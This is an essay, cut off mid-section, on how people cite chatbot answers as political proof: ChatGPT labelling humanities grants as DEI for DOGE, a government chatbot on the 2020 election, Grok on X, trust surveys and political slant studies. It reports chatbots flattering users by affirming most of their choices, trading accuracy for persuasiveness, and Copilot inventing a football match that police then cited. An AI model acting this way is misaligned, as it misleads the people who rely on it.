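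Avoiding a subject can also leave errors in place. Benjamin and colleagues note that earlier, much smaller studies had reported genetic effects on behavior ten to a hundred times as large as the ones they found, and that correcting those errors required large studies. Erik Parens of the Hastings Center sympathizes with the impulse to ban research on the genetics of education but too argues against a ban.

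Any review of social risk would also have to apply the same standard to political uses on the left and the right. *Quantifying and contextualizing the impact of bioRxiv preprints* reports that genetics papers drew disproportionately right-leaning lay audiences on social media, while ecology papers drew left-leaning ones. This doesn't show that either audience misused the research, but a funder that asked only geneticists for a plan would mainly be watching for misuse on the right.

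Putting caveats into figures would not require anyone to give up a study, so it is largely not open to the charge of censorship. It might have helped with Xing's chart, since whoever relabeled it would also have had to erase the caveat. It would not have prevented the Buffalo table, which an anonymous user built from a supplementary file and a public database.

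## How are AI answers being used as political proof?

In April 2025 the US government canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants, several hundred of them after ChatGPT linked the projects to a cause the new administration opposed. The grant holders sued, and the court made officials hand over their spreadsheets and testify under oath, so the record includes the exact question they asked ChatGPT.

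### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and research. Outside experts, staff and an advisory council normally review an application before the agency's chair decides whether to fund it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a broad term for efforts to include groups that institutions have excluded or treated unfairly. He also created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut spending.

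The agency's own staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, according to *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Colleen McMahon, the judge who heard the case. They rated each grant's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A". On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted that these labels were subjective.

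Fox then turned to the grants that the staff had marked "N/A", which numbered 1,162 according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by the grant holders' side that McMahon often cites. For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to "respond factually" in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No", then a brief explanation. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

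Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. He counted any grant about a particular minority group as DEI, whether the group was defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion.

### Were ChatGPT's answers right?

The wording of the question strongly influenced the answers. It asked whether a project related to DEI "at all", and much work in the humanities does, because most of it concerns some group of people and their culture. Asking for a factual reply could not fix this, because whether a project counts as DEI depends on a definition, and nobody had supplied one.

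One of the grants was for a documentary about the 1873 Colfax massacre, in which a white militia killed many Black people in Louisiana. The agency's staff had marked it "N/A". ChatGPT answered "yes" because the massacre "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed, explaining that the film focused on "a singular race", but Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not think the grant involved DEI. They could all have agreed on the film's content and still disagreed about the label.

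Other answers were wrong by any ordinary definition of DEI. ChatGPT linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, with an explanation that mentioned no disadvantaged group but ended in "#DEI". It also flagged a whaling museum's request for money to create an "inclusive" experience around a whale skeleton, apparently because of that one word.

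McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. This is possible, but the court did not test it, and ChatGPT also answered "no" several hundred times. The very loose question could explain most of the strange answers just as well. Someone could check by rerunning the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and without "at all", and counting how many answers changed.

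### What happened to a "yes" and to a "no"

Press reports conflict on how many grants ChatGPT flagged, and the court's opinion gives no separate count. Fox combined ChatGPT's "yes" answers with all the grants that the staff had rated high, medium or low to make a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants, so that figure is too high for ChatGPT alone. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged about 400 other grants. If all of those were among the 1,162 that Fox submitted, ChatGPT answered "yes" for roughly 760, or about two in three.

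A "no" from ChatGPT rarely saved a grant. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed that the remaining 400 or so grants were wasteful unless they fit the administration's priorities. DOGE's cancellation lists grew to about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. ChatGPT's answers therefore had little effect on which grants survived, but in several hundred cases they supplied a reason for a cancellation that would probably have happened anyway.

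The spreadsheet that Fox sent to McDonald had columns headed "Yes/No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". The second column contained either ChatGPT's explanation, word for word, or a note that the agency had found DEI involvement. It did not include the question put to ChatGPT, which contained the words "at all", or mention that nobody had defined DEI. McDonald testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT.

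He still saw that some of the reasons were bad, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff typed McDonald's name on the letters sent to grant holders. The letters mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT and said that the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. In May DOGE announced on X that it had canceled the grants and that future money would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

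Fox may have used ChatGPT to make a political choice look scientific, or he may simply have wanted to get through 1,162 descriptions quickly. The instruction to "respond factually" and the column of one-line reasons fit the first explanation, but he called the answers an "intermediary step". The classification problem also began before AI was involved. The agency's own staff had rated one book project "medium" because it discussed white supremacy and discrimination against Black women.

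### "The devil made me do it"

The government argued in court that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to a Flip Wilson comedy character who excused her behavior by saying, "The devil made me do it." She also pointed out that lawyers who cite cases invented by AI don't escape punishment by blaming the software.

McMahon concluded that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the two could not be treated as separate actors. Her reasons were that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, decided that a connection to DEI should count against a grant, and then adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation, and under oath he defended several of the classifications as correct.

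On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant holders. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing people for viewpoints it disliked and for their perceived association with the Biden administration, and the Fifth Amendment by sorting grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. She also found that Congress had never given DOGE the power to cancel the agency's grants. McMahon wrote that many of ChatGPT's classifications were incoherent but that this did not matter, so the government would have lost even if they had all been accurate.

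The government also made the more serious argument that voters had elected an administration with new priorities and that it need not subsidize every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that a new administration may change what it funds in the future, within the limits Congress has set, but held that it may not take back existing grants because of the views they express. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

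This argument at least makes the value premise explicit. Anyone who wants to cancel the grants must hold that taxpayers should not pay for this kind of scholarship. Congress disagreed when it told the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, among others. People can argue about which view is better, but a "yes" from ChatGPT doesn't support either one.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

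On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government. The chatbot's answers contradicted the president on the 2020 election, climate change and term limits, as Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. The chatbot then stopped answering some political questions.

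Katz (2026), in *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*, reported on the afternoon of the launch that the chatbot had stopped answering the question of who won the 2020 election. The next day Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers and others got refusals. This could be because the system was being changed gradually or because models generate text partly at random.

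Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reported that the White House had told CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale that the chatbot would be "updated". Weissert's headline attributed the refusals to the White House. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) mentioned only speculation about interference and noted that the chatbot still debunked some of the president's other claims.

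Trump's opponents publicized the answers. Marc Elias, a lawyer who has long represented Democrats, questioned the chatbot on the first afternoon and described the results in a Democracy Docket newsletter, *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies*. He called the chatbot "more truthful than any actual person working for Trump".

The answer about the 2020 election was accurate. Joe Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232, and courts rejected dozens of challenges to the result. "Who won the 2020 election?" is also a fair question with a short answer, so quoting that answer doesn't omit any conditions or value judgments. In this respect, Elias and others who cited it had a much stronger case than DOGE.

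But the chatbot's answer added almost nothing to the evidence. A language model's answer about who won is based on what people have written, and anyone who doubts the certified results has no good reason to trust a summary of them. The answer was useful because it looked as though Trump's own government had admitted the truth. However, there is no sign that an official wrote or approved it. It is better evidence of what was in the model's training data or search results than of what anyone in the administration believes.

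Citing the chatbot's answers as proof is also risky for the people who do it, because its responses can change when the facts haven't. Its answer on Tuesday was that Biden won, and on Wednesday it refused to answer. The election result was equally certain on both days, so neither response is evidence of who won. The same problem would arise if Republicans quoted a government chatbot against a Democratic president.

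Some of the other questions were less simple. Elias described his subject as Trump's "attacks on elections and democracy", which is already a verdict. A correct answer about whether humans are warming the planet can easily end up in a post about how quickly to cut emissions, a decision that also depends on what people value.

### Grok as referee

On X, which Elon Musk owns, a user can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, under another person's post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies publicly in the thread. Users routinely do this to challenge opponents.

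The largest study of this habit, *@Grok Is This True?* (2025) by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, collected about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks that X users made to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These requests averaged roughly 7,000 a day and made up 7.6% of all direct interactions with the two bots. The main subjects were politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both bots rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. This alone doesn't show that the bots are slanted, because Republicans and Democrats may have posted different proportions of false claims.

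When users asked both bots about the same post, the verdicts agreed 53% of the time. In 14% of cases, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false, so in those cases a user who disliked one verdict could have gotten the opposite one by switching bots. For a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers 55% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore came from posts that were hard for anyone to rate. A post on X often mixes a statistic, a prediction and an insult, and a user who asks "is this true?" doesn't specify which one to check.

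Grok did much worse during fast-moving news. In June 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab studied about 130,000 posts in which Grok took part in discussions of the war between Israel and Iran. One widely shared AI-generated video appeared to show a bombed airport. The researchers found 312 replies about the video, in which Grok sometimes switched within minutes between confirming and denying the damage. Some replies named the wrong city. Users could take a screenshot of whichever reply suited them.

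Even a well-supported answer can depend on a choice that readers overlook. That same month a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in American politics since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. Most databases of extremist killings support the claim about deaths. The claim about frequency is less secure, because it depends on whether one counts riots, threats and damage to property, and the starting year also affects the totals. People who quoted the answer against the right usually had no reason to mention any of this. Musk called it "objectively false" and said he was working on it, which was no more careful, since he did not give a better count. (xAI has changed Grok's instructions several times.)

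Politicians also reject Grok when its answers are unfavorable to them. In May 2025, Grok answered a question about the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene by mentioning critics who thought her conduct conflicted with her Christian faith. She responded that Grok was left-leaning and spread propaganda. A language model can't settle whether someone is a good Christian, so she was right to object to its being used as a judge, though the same objection would apply if it had praised her.

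### When leaders ask privately

In October 2026, a demand for records of President Trump's reported use of Grok raised a different problem. If a president consults a chatbot in private, nobody else can see how he framed the question or which parts of the reply he ignored. Elias and the users on X cited answers in public, so anyone could look at the question and dispute the reply.

A demand for records is not evidence of what they contain, and using Grok does not mean it influenced a decision. Establishing influence would require the questions and answers with their dates, some evidence of what the president intended beforehand, and a change that other advice doesn't explain as well. Without these, it is equally possible that he asked for arguments to support a decision he had already made, as politicians often do with human advisers. There is also no basis yet for judging whether the answers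 were right.

Other leaders have been more open. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. This was a little unfair, since a prime minister who asks what others have done, or whether the opposite view might be right, still has to make the decision and answer for it. The criticism would be fairer if he defended a policy by saying ChatGPT recommended it.

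### India, Albania and Britain

In March 2025, thousands of people in India began asking Grok about politics after it answered one user with Hindi slang and insults. The BBC reported that when someone asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi or the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi was more honest, Grok favored Gandhi. It also described Modi's interviews as seeming scripted. Modi's critics happily shared the replies, and the government said it was in touch with X about them.

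The user chose to compare the two politicians on honesty. A supporter of Modi could have asked which of them had more experience of running a government, and Grok would probably have named Modi. Honesty is also hard to measure. One could count false statements, broken promises or corruption cases, but each method would need rules about what to include. Grok's reply was therefore an opinion, neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. It became news because it did not seem to be any person's opinion.

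In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister responsible for public procurement. He promised that government contracts would become "100% free of corruption", arguing that a machine cannot take bribes or favor relatives. He claimed Diella would be objective because it was a machine, not because of any answer it had given. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Diella had not yet awarded any contracts by which people could judge Rama's promise.

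Even an incorruptible machine would not be enough to prevent corruption, because officials still write the requirements for each contract and enter the bids, and they could favor a company before the software compares anything. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest in an investigation into alleged bid-rigging by people, not by the software.

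A British case involved a false AI answer. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, a decision that divided British politicians. The police had given the committee a risk report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place. The chief constable at first told members of Parliament that his force did not use AI, but in January 2026 he admitted that the error had come from Microsoft's Copilot.

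The police reasonably looked for past trouble involving Maccabi's supporters. But their report presented a match that Copilot had invented as fact, without naming the source, so the committee had no particular reason to check it. Removing the match weakens the police's case, but the report also contained other evidence, and people still disagree about whether the ban was justified.

### How common is this?

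Nobody has a good count of how often people use AI answers as political proof. The figures from X show that people ask bots to check political claims very often, but most may simply want to know the answer. Renault and colleagues counted requests, not how often someone used a reply to try to win an argument. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 7% of people said they used AI chatbots for news every week, as did 15% of those under 25. Some of them presumably repeat what they read when they argue about politics, but the survey did not ask about that.

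The individual cases are even weaker evidence of frequency. Journalists write about AI answers that are funny or embarrassing, such as when a chatbot contradicts the president or connects the Boston Pops with DEI. They are unlikely to report on a councilor who quotes a correct unemployment figure from Gemini, so the known cases are probably stranger and more often wrong than typical ones. They also can't show whether the left or the right uses AI answers this way more often.

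Researchers could get a better estimate by searching parliamentary debates, campaign posts and court filings for the names of the main models, then checking a random sample of the answers people cited. This would still miss any use that officials did not disclose. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and described them as the complete record of its decision. The evidence about ChatGPT came out only after McMahon ordered a wider search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

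## Why do people take AI answers as objective, and when are they right to?

Citing an AI answer in a political argument helps only if the audience respects AI answers, and surveys give different impressions of how many do. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, found that 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. But the government and the parties did little better. Only 13% had much trust in the federal government's information about elections and politics, down from 22% in 2024, and about half thought that each party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts.

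Internationally, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put trust in news from chatbots at 20%, compared with 37% for news in general. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. Good experiences may build trust, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to start using them.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on surveys in 70 countries, is much more favorable to AI. It reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) instead described the research as finding that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Those figures don't establish that 58% trust chatbots more. If the newsletter's figures are right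 and everyone either trusts or doesn't, the share who trust a chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%. In one survey round, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 38% trusted AI to make better decisions for them than government representatives would.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots for trust to act in people's best interests. This kind of trust differs from believing that a source is accurate or neutral. A patient can trust her doctor to act in her best interests and still expect him to be partisan about health policy.

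### No interests and no visible author

People may trust AI partly because it seems to have nothing to gain, unlike a columnist who wants readers or a minister who wants votes. Albania's prime minister relied on this idea when he promised that a virtual minister would end corruption.

People may also take AI answers as objective because the answers have no visible author. Readers of a newspaper column can find out who wrote it and what else that person has written. Many people's choices shape a chatbot's answer, but nobody signs it. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who consider asking chatbots about health and relationships, reports that several respondents saw chatbots as inherently free of bias toward any one human position. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.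 Many people apparently don't think of the company as the author, although it has an interest in keeping its customers and avoiding regulation.

The lack of an author can also count against AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that people expect authenticity and accountability from anyone who tries to persuade them politically. It therefore predicts that voters will find AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach. But voters may feel differently about a chatbot they chose to ask than about a message they didn't request.

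### Warnings that the model favors the other party

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether seeming neutral helps a model persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each person had a three-round conversation about one such belief with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without fabricating evidence.

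Before the conversation, they randomly assigned people to four groups. The control group saw only a waiting screen. The second group read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" on contested issues. The third read a milder partisan warning, which said that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read a stronger version that added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

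Republicans who got the stronger warning learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers could make the same company look partisan in either direction using only true statements.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and the lighter one by 23%. In the control group, 34% of people abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

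The general notice had no detectable effect. It reduced persuasion by an estimated 0.03 points, though the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.2, a sixth of the persuasion in the control group. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the notice did.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used another model to compare the transcripts in pairs. They found that people who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more than the control group but were not clearly more dismissive. These participants also became less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

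This is good evidence that apparent neutrality makes a model more persuasive. It doesn't show that neutrality accounts for 28% of a model's influence, because some people probably disbelieved the warning and others may have argued out of party loyalty. Most of the model's persuasive effect remained despite the warning. The experiment also tested only one model, in one short conversation per person.

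The warnings didn't necessarily improve anyone's judgment either. They gave no information about whether ChatGPT's case against rent control was sound, yet they left more people holding beliefs that most economists reject. However, one of the six statements was not purely factual. It held that the federal government should cut spending when it is in financial difficulty, as a household must.

### Long answers full of facts

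People who ask about an unfamiliar subject usually can't judge the answer directly. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites research suggesting that they rely instead on surface cues, such as professional language and a confident tone. A long reply with many figures may look carefully researched even if some of the figures are wrong.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly varied the strategy they told the models to use. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than either. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended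 to make them less accurate, so being convincing does not make an answer more likely to be true.

A later experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers then coached the debaters and limited the AI to human speed and message length, the two were equally persuasive.

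Both experiments measured whether people changed their opinions, not whether they judged the source to be objective. A source can persuade people without seeming objective, as a lawyer can persuade a jury that knows which side she represents.

### Better ratings, similar donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both what participants did and what they thought of their advisers. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was ChatGPT or a person.

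People rated the AI advisers as more rational than the human ones by 0.98 standard deviations, and as more trustworthy by 0.92. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI adviser would be rated more rational than a randomly chosen human one about three times in four. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and chance could easily explain these differences in donations.

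The AI and human advisers recommended almost the same thing, so this result does not show that people ignore advisers they trust. Among those who suggested a sum, the AI advisers suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly what it would do with the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it advised people, it adapted to them. About 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person wanted to do, compared with 47% of the human ones.

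People may therefore see an AI as objective partly because it agrees with them. Maier and colleagues found that people who thought their adviser was on their side tended to find it less manipulative, whether it was human or AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of AI that flatters its users, describes a search of participants' comments for mentions of objectivity. In one of the sample comments, a participant praises the AI's "helpful guidance free from bias".

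The AI advisers also wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and shared facts more often. People may have rated them highly because they were machines or because they explained more. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show people identical advice and change only the stated source.

### Does success in mathematics carry over to politics?

People might also assume that a system able to solve famous mathematical problems must be good at tax policy, though some evidence suggests they don't do so automatically. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found that people relied less on algorithms for tasks they considered subjective, and more when the researchers made a task seem objective.

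The experiments predate today's chatbots. If the result still holds, success in mathematics would make AI more credible in politics mainly when someone presents a political question as a technical one. The DOGE employee who told ChatGPT to "respond factually" about an undefined term did something similar.

### When it makes sense to defer

It is often rational to believe a source that knows more than you do. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) uses a definition under which a source is an epistemic authority for someone in a given field only if it is much better placed to know than they are and they recognize this. The same model could therefore be an authority on tax law for a shopkeeper but not for a tax lawyer, and on another subject it could be an authority for neither of them.

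*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people rely on calculators and clocks, usually without treating them as expert authorities. A chatbot seems more like a human expert because it explains its answers. Lange worries that AI systems lack the hesitation and other signs that show when a human expert is out of her depth. Many chatbots now hedge and display their reasoning, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displayed reasoning can itself encourage people to defer.

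Some philosophers, notably Linda Zagzebski, hold that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons and not merely add to them. They argue that deferring in this way to a more reliable authority makes a person right more often. Suppose an AI answers 90% of the yes-or-no questions in some field correctly, a user answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions. The user will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the AI, but only 75% of the time if she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin.

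Lange prefers to count the AI's answer as a strong reason that people weigh together with their others. He would have them withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the AI has shown itself reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable source disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the AI probably did not consider.

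The coin-tossing example fits these conditions because it assumes that someone has measured the 90% on questions of the same kind. For most political questions, nobody has a comparable figure.

### A proof that anyone can check

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas look alike, but the determinant remains fairly easy to calculate for large tables. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as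 a fixed power of the table's size.

Few people could follow such a proof, but both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A small core program in Lean tests whether each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The test doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a faulty step would have failed whether the model had fabricated it or its developer had wanted a particular answer.

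Users still have to trust the core program, although others can inspect it. They must also confirm that the proof contains no extra assumptions, which Lean can list for them. Specialists must check that the definitions written in Lean describe VP and VNP, because with a wrong definition, the proof would establish a different theorem. But the definitions are far shorter than the proof, and nobody has to trust the model, so mechanical objectivity does secure accuracy in this case.

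### Why an immigration verdict is different

Suppose the same model concludes that the United States should cut immigration. No program can check that conclusion, and economists disagree even about factual questions behind it, such as whether immigration lowers wages. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and Miami's workforce suddenly grew by about 7%. The economist David Card found in 1990 that the wages of less-skilled workers there had hardly changed. George Borjas reexamined the episode in 2017, looking only at non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school, and found that their wages had fallen by 10% to 30%. Critics replied that his sample was small and that its racial makeup had changed.

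If a model reports only one of these findings, its answer in effect favors one side of a dispute among economists. A reader would have to look at the studies to discover this, because the model may repeat the same finding if asked again.

Better data would not remove the value premise. Suppose someone wrote the argument in Lean, a proof checker, with the premises that a government should do whatever most raises the pay of its poorest citizens and that cutting immigration would do that. Lean would confirm that the government should cut immigration if those premises hold. It would also confirm an argument for more immigration from the premises that foreigners' gains count as much as citizens' losses and that the gains are larger. Because a proof checker takes its premises as given, it can show that an argument needs a value premise but not that the premise is right.

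Perhaps a model could also become an authority on values, if some people or systems have better moral judgment than others. Such an authority would be hard to recognize, though. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but checking a moral adviser's record requires moral judgments. People who disagree about what a government owes foreigners will also disagree about which adviser has the better record.

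### The case for citing AI on political facts

Many political questions can be answered more objectively than whether an immigration policy is right, though not with the certainty of a mathematical proof. For example, public records can confirm whether a bill abolishes a tax credit or how a senator voted on it.

The best argument for citing AI on such questions is that the likely alternatives are worse. Few voters will read a 900-page bill, but an LLM can find the relevant clause in seconds. Without one, many would depend on a campaign's summary. In the study of fact-checking on X, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers nearly as often as they agreed with one another. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, conversations with ChatGPT moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the view most economists hold.

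Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong independently, both will be wrong on only 1%. If they learned the same mistakes from the same text, both will be wrong on the same 10%, and comparing their answers won't reveal any of those errors.

Checking the underlying source is better than relying on an AI answer alone, but many people don't do it. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 9% of people said they used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original reports, which is fewer than half of the chatbot users.

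Suppose a councilor tells a meeting that "the AI says burglaries are down." A skeptic has little to examine and can only ask a chatbot himself. If she gives the police figures and the years she compared, he can look them up and object if she started from an unusually bad year. It then doesn't matter that an AI helped her find the figures.

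## Are AI answers neutral, and how easily can they be steered?

Most studies find that the leading chatbots lean somewhat to the left on American political questions. Grok is the exception, and its results vary between studies. The size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers ask their questions, so a user who wants a particular answer can often get it by changing the question. The company that runs a chatbot can also shift its answers, and so can people who publish websites for it to find.

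### Questionnaires, ratings and paired requests

The easiest way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a political quiz designed for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers produce an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, both from −10 to 10. But few users talk to a chatbot this way, and the test forces a model to choose one side when it would normally explain both.

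In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test in 14 languages to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other conditions. Most models' average scores fell on the libertarian left, but the instructions, language and answer format all shifted the scores considerably.

A score near the center doesn't show that a model is moderate. A model that picks options at random, or always picks the first one listed, also averages zero once researchers shuffle the options. Debevc and colleagues suspect that this is why the smallest models scored near the center. A single run is even less informative. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, and random answers give that score a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a model that ignored the statements could easily look mildly left-wing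 or right-wing.

Studies that ask people to rate ordinary answers come closer to how people use chatbots. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs for partisan slant, without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that across 180,126 judgments, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

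People with strong views tend to think that even balanced coverage favors their opponents, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This might explain why Republicans saw a left-wing slant, but not why Democrats saw one too. Raters can also mistake an accurate answer for a biased one when the facts help one party. That is less of a problem here, because most of the questions were about values.

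Researchers can test for bias with the paired method, making the same request from opposite sides and comparing the results. Some developers use it in their own bias tests. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis 2026) applied it to GPT 5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and used three other models to score each answer from −2 (entirely for one side) to 2 (entirely for the other). Texts requested in favor of more open immigration averaged −1.82, almost as one-sided as possible, while those requested in favor of restriction averaged only 0.85. A speechwriter who wanted less immigration would have gotten a more hedged draft than one who wanted more. The gap on climate change was similar (−1.98 for urgent action and 1.00 against), but it is harder to interpret because there is strong evidence that climate change is serious.

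Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, published a larger audit in May 2026, covering 12,542 expert-judged answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left, while Grok's mostly favored the right. Forum AI's headline figure, from *Introducing NewsBench*, was that 90% of answers about the midterm elections were materially flawed. But that figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets, so it doesn't show how often the answers were slanted.

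### The same model with different questions

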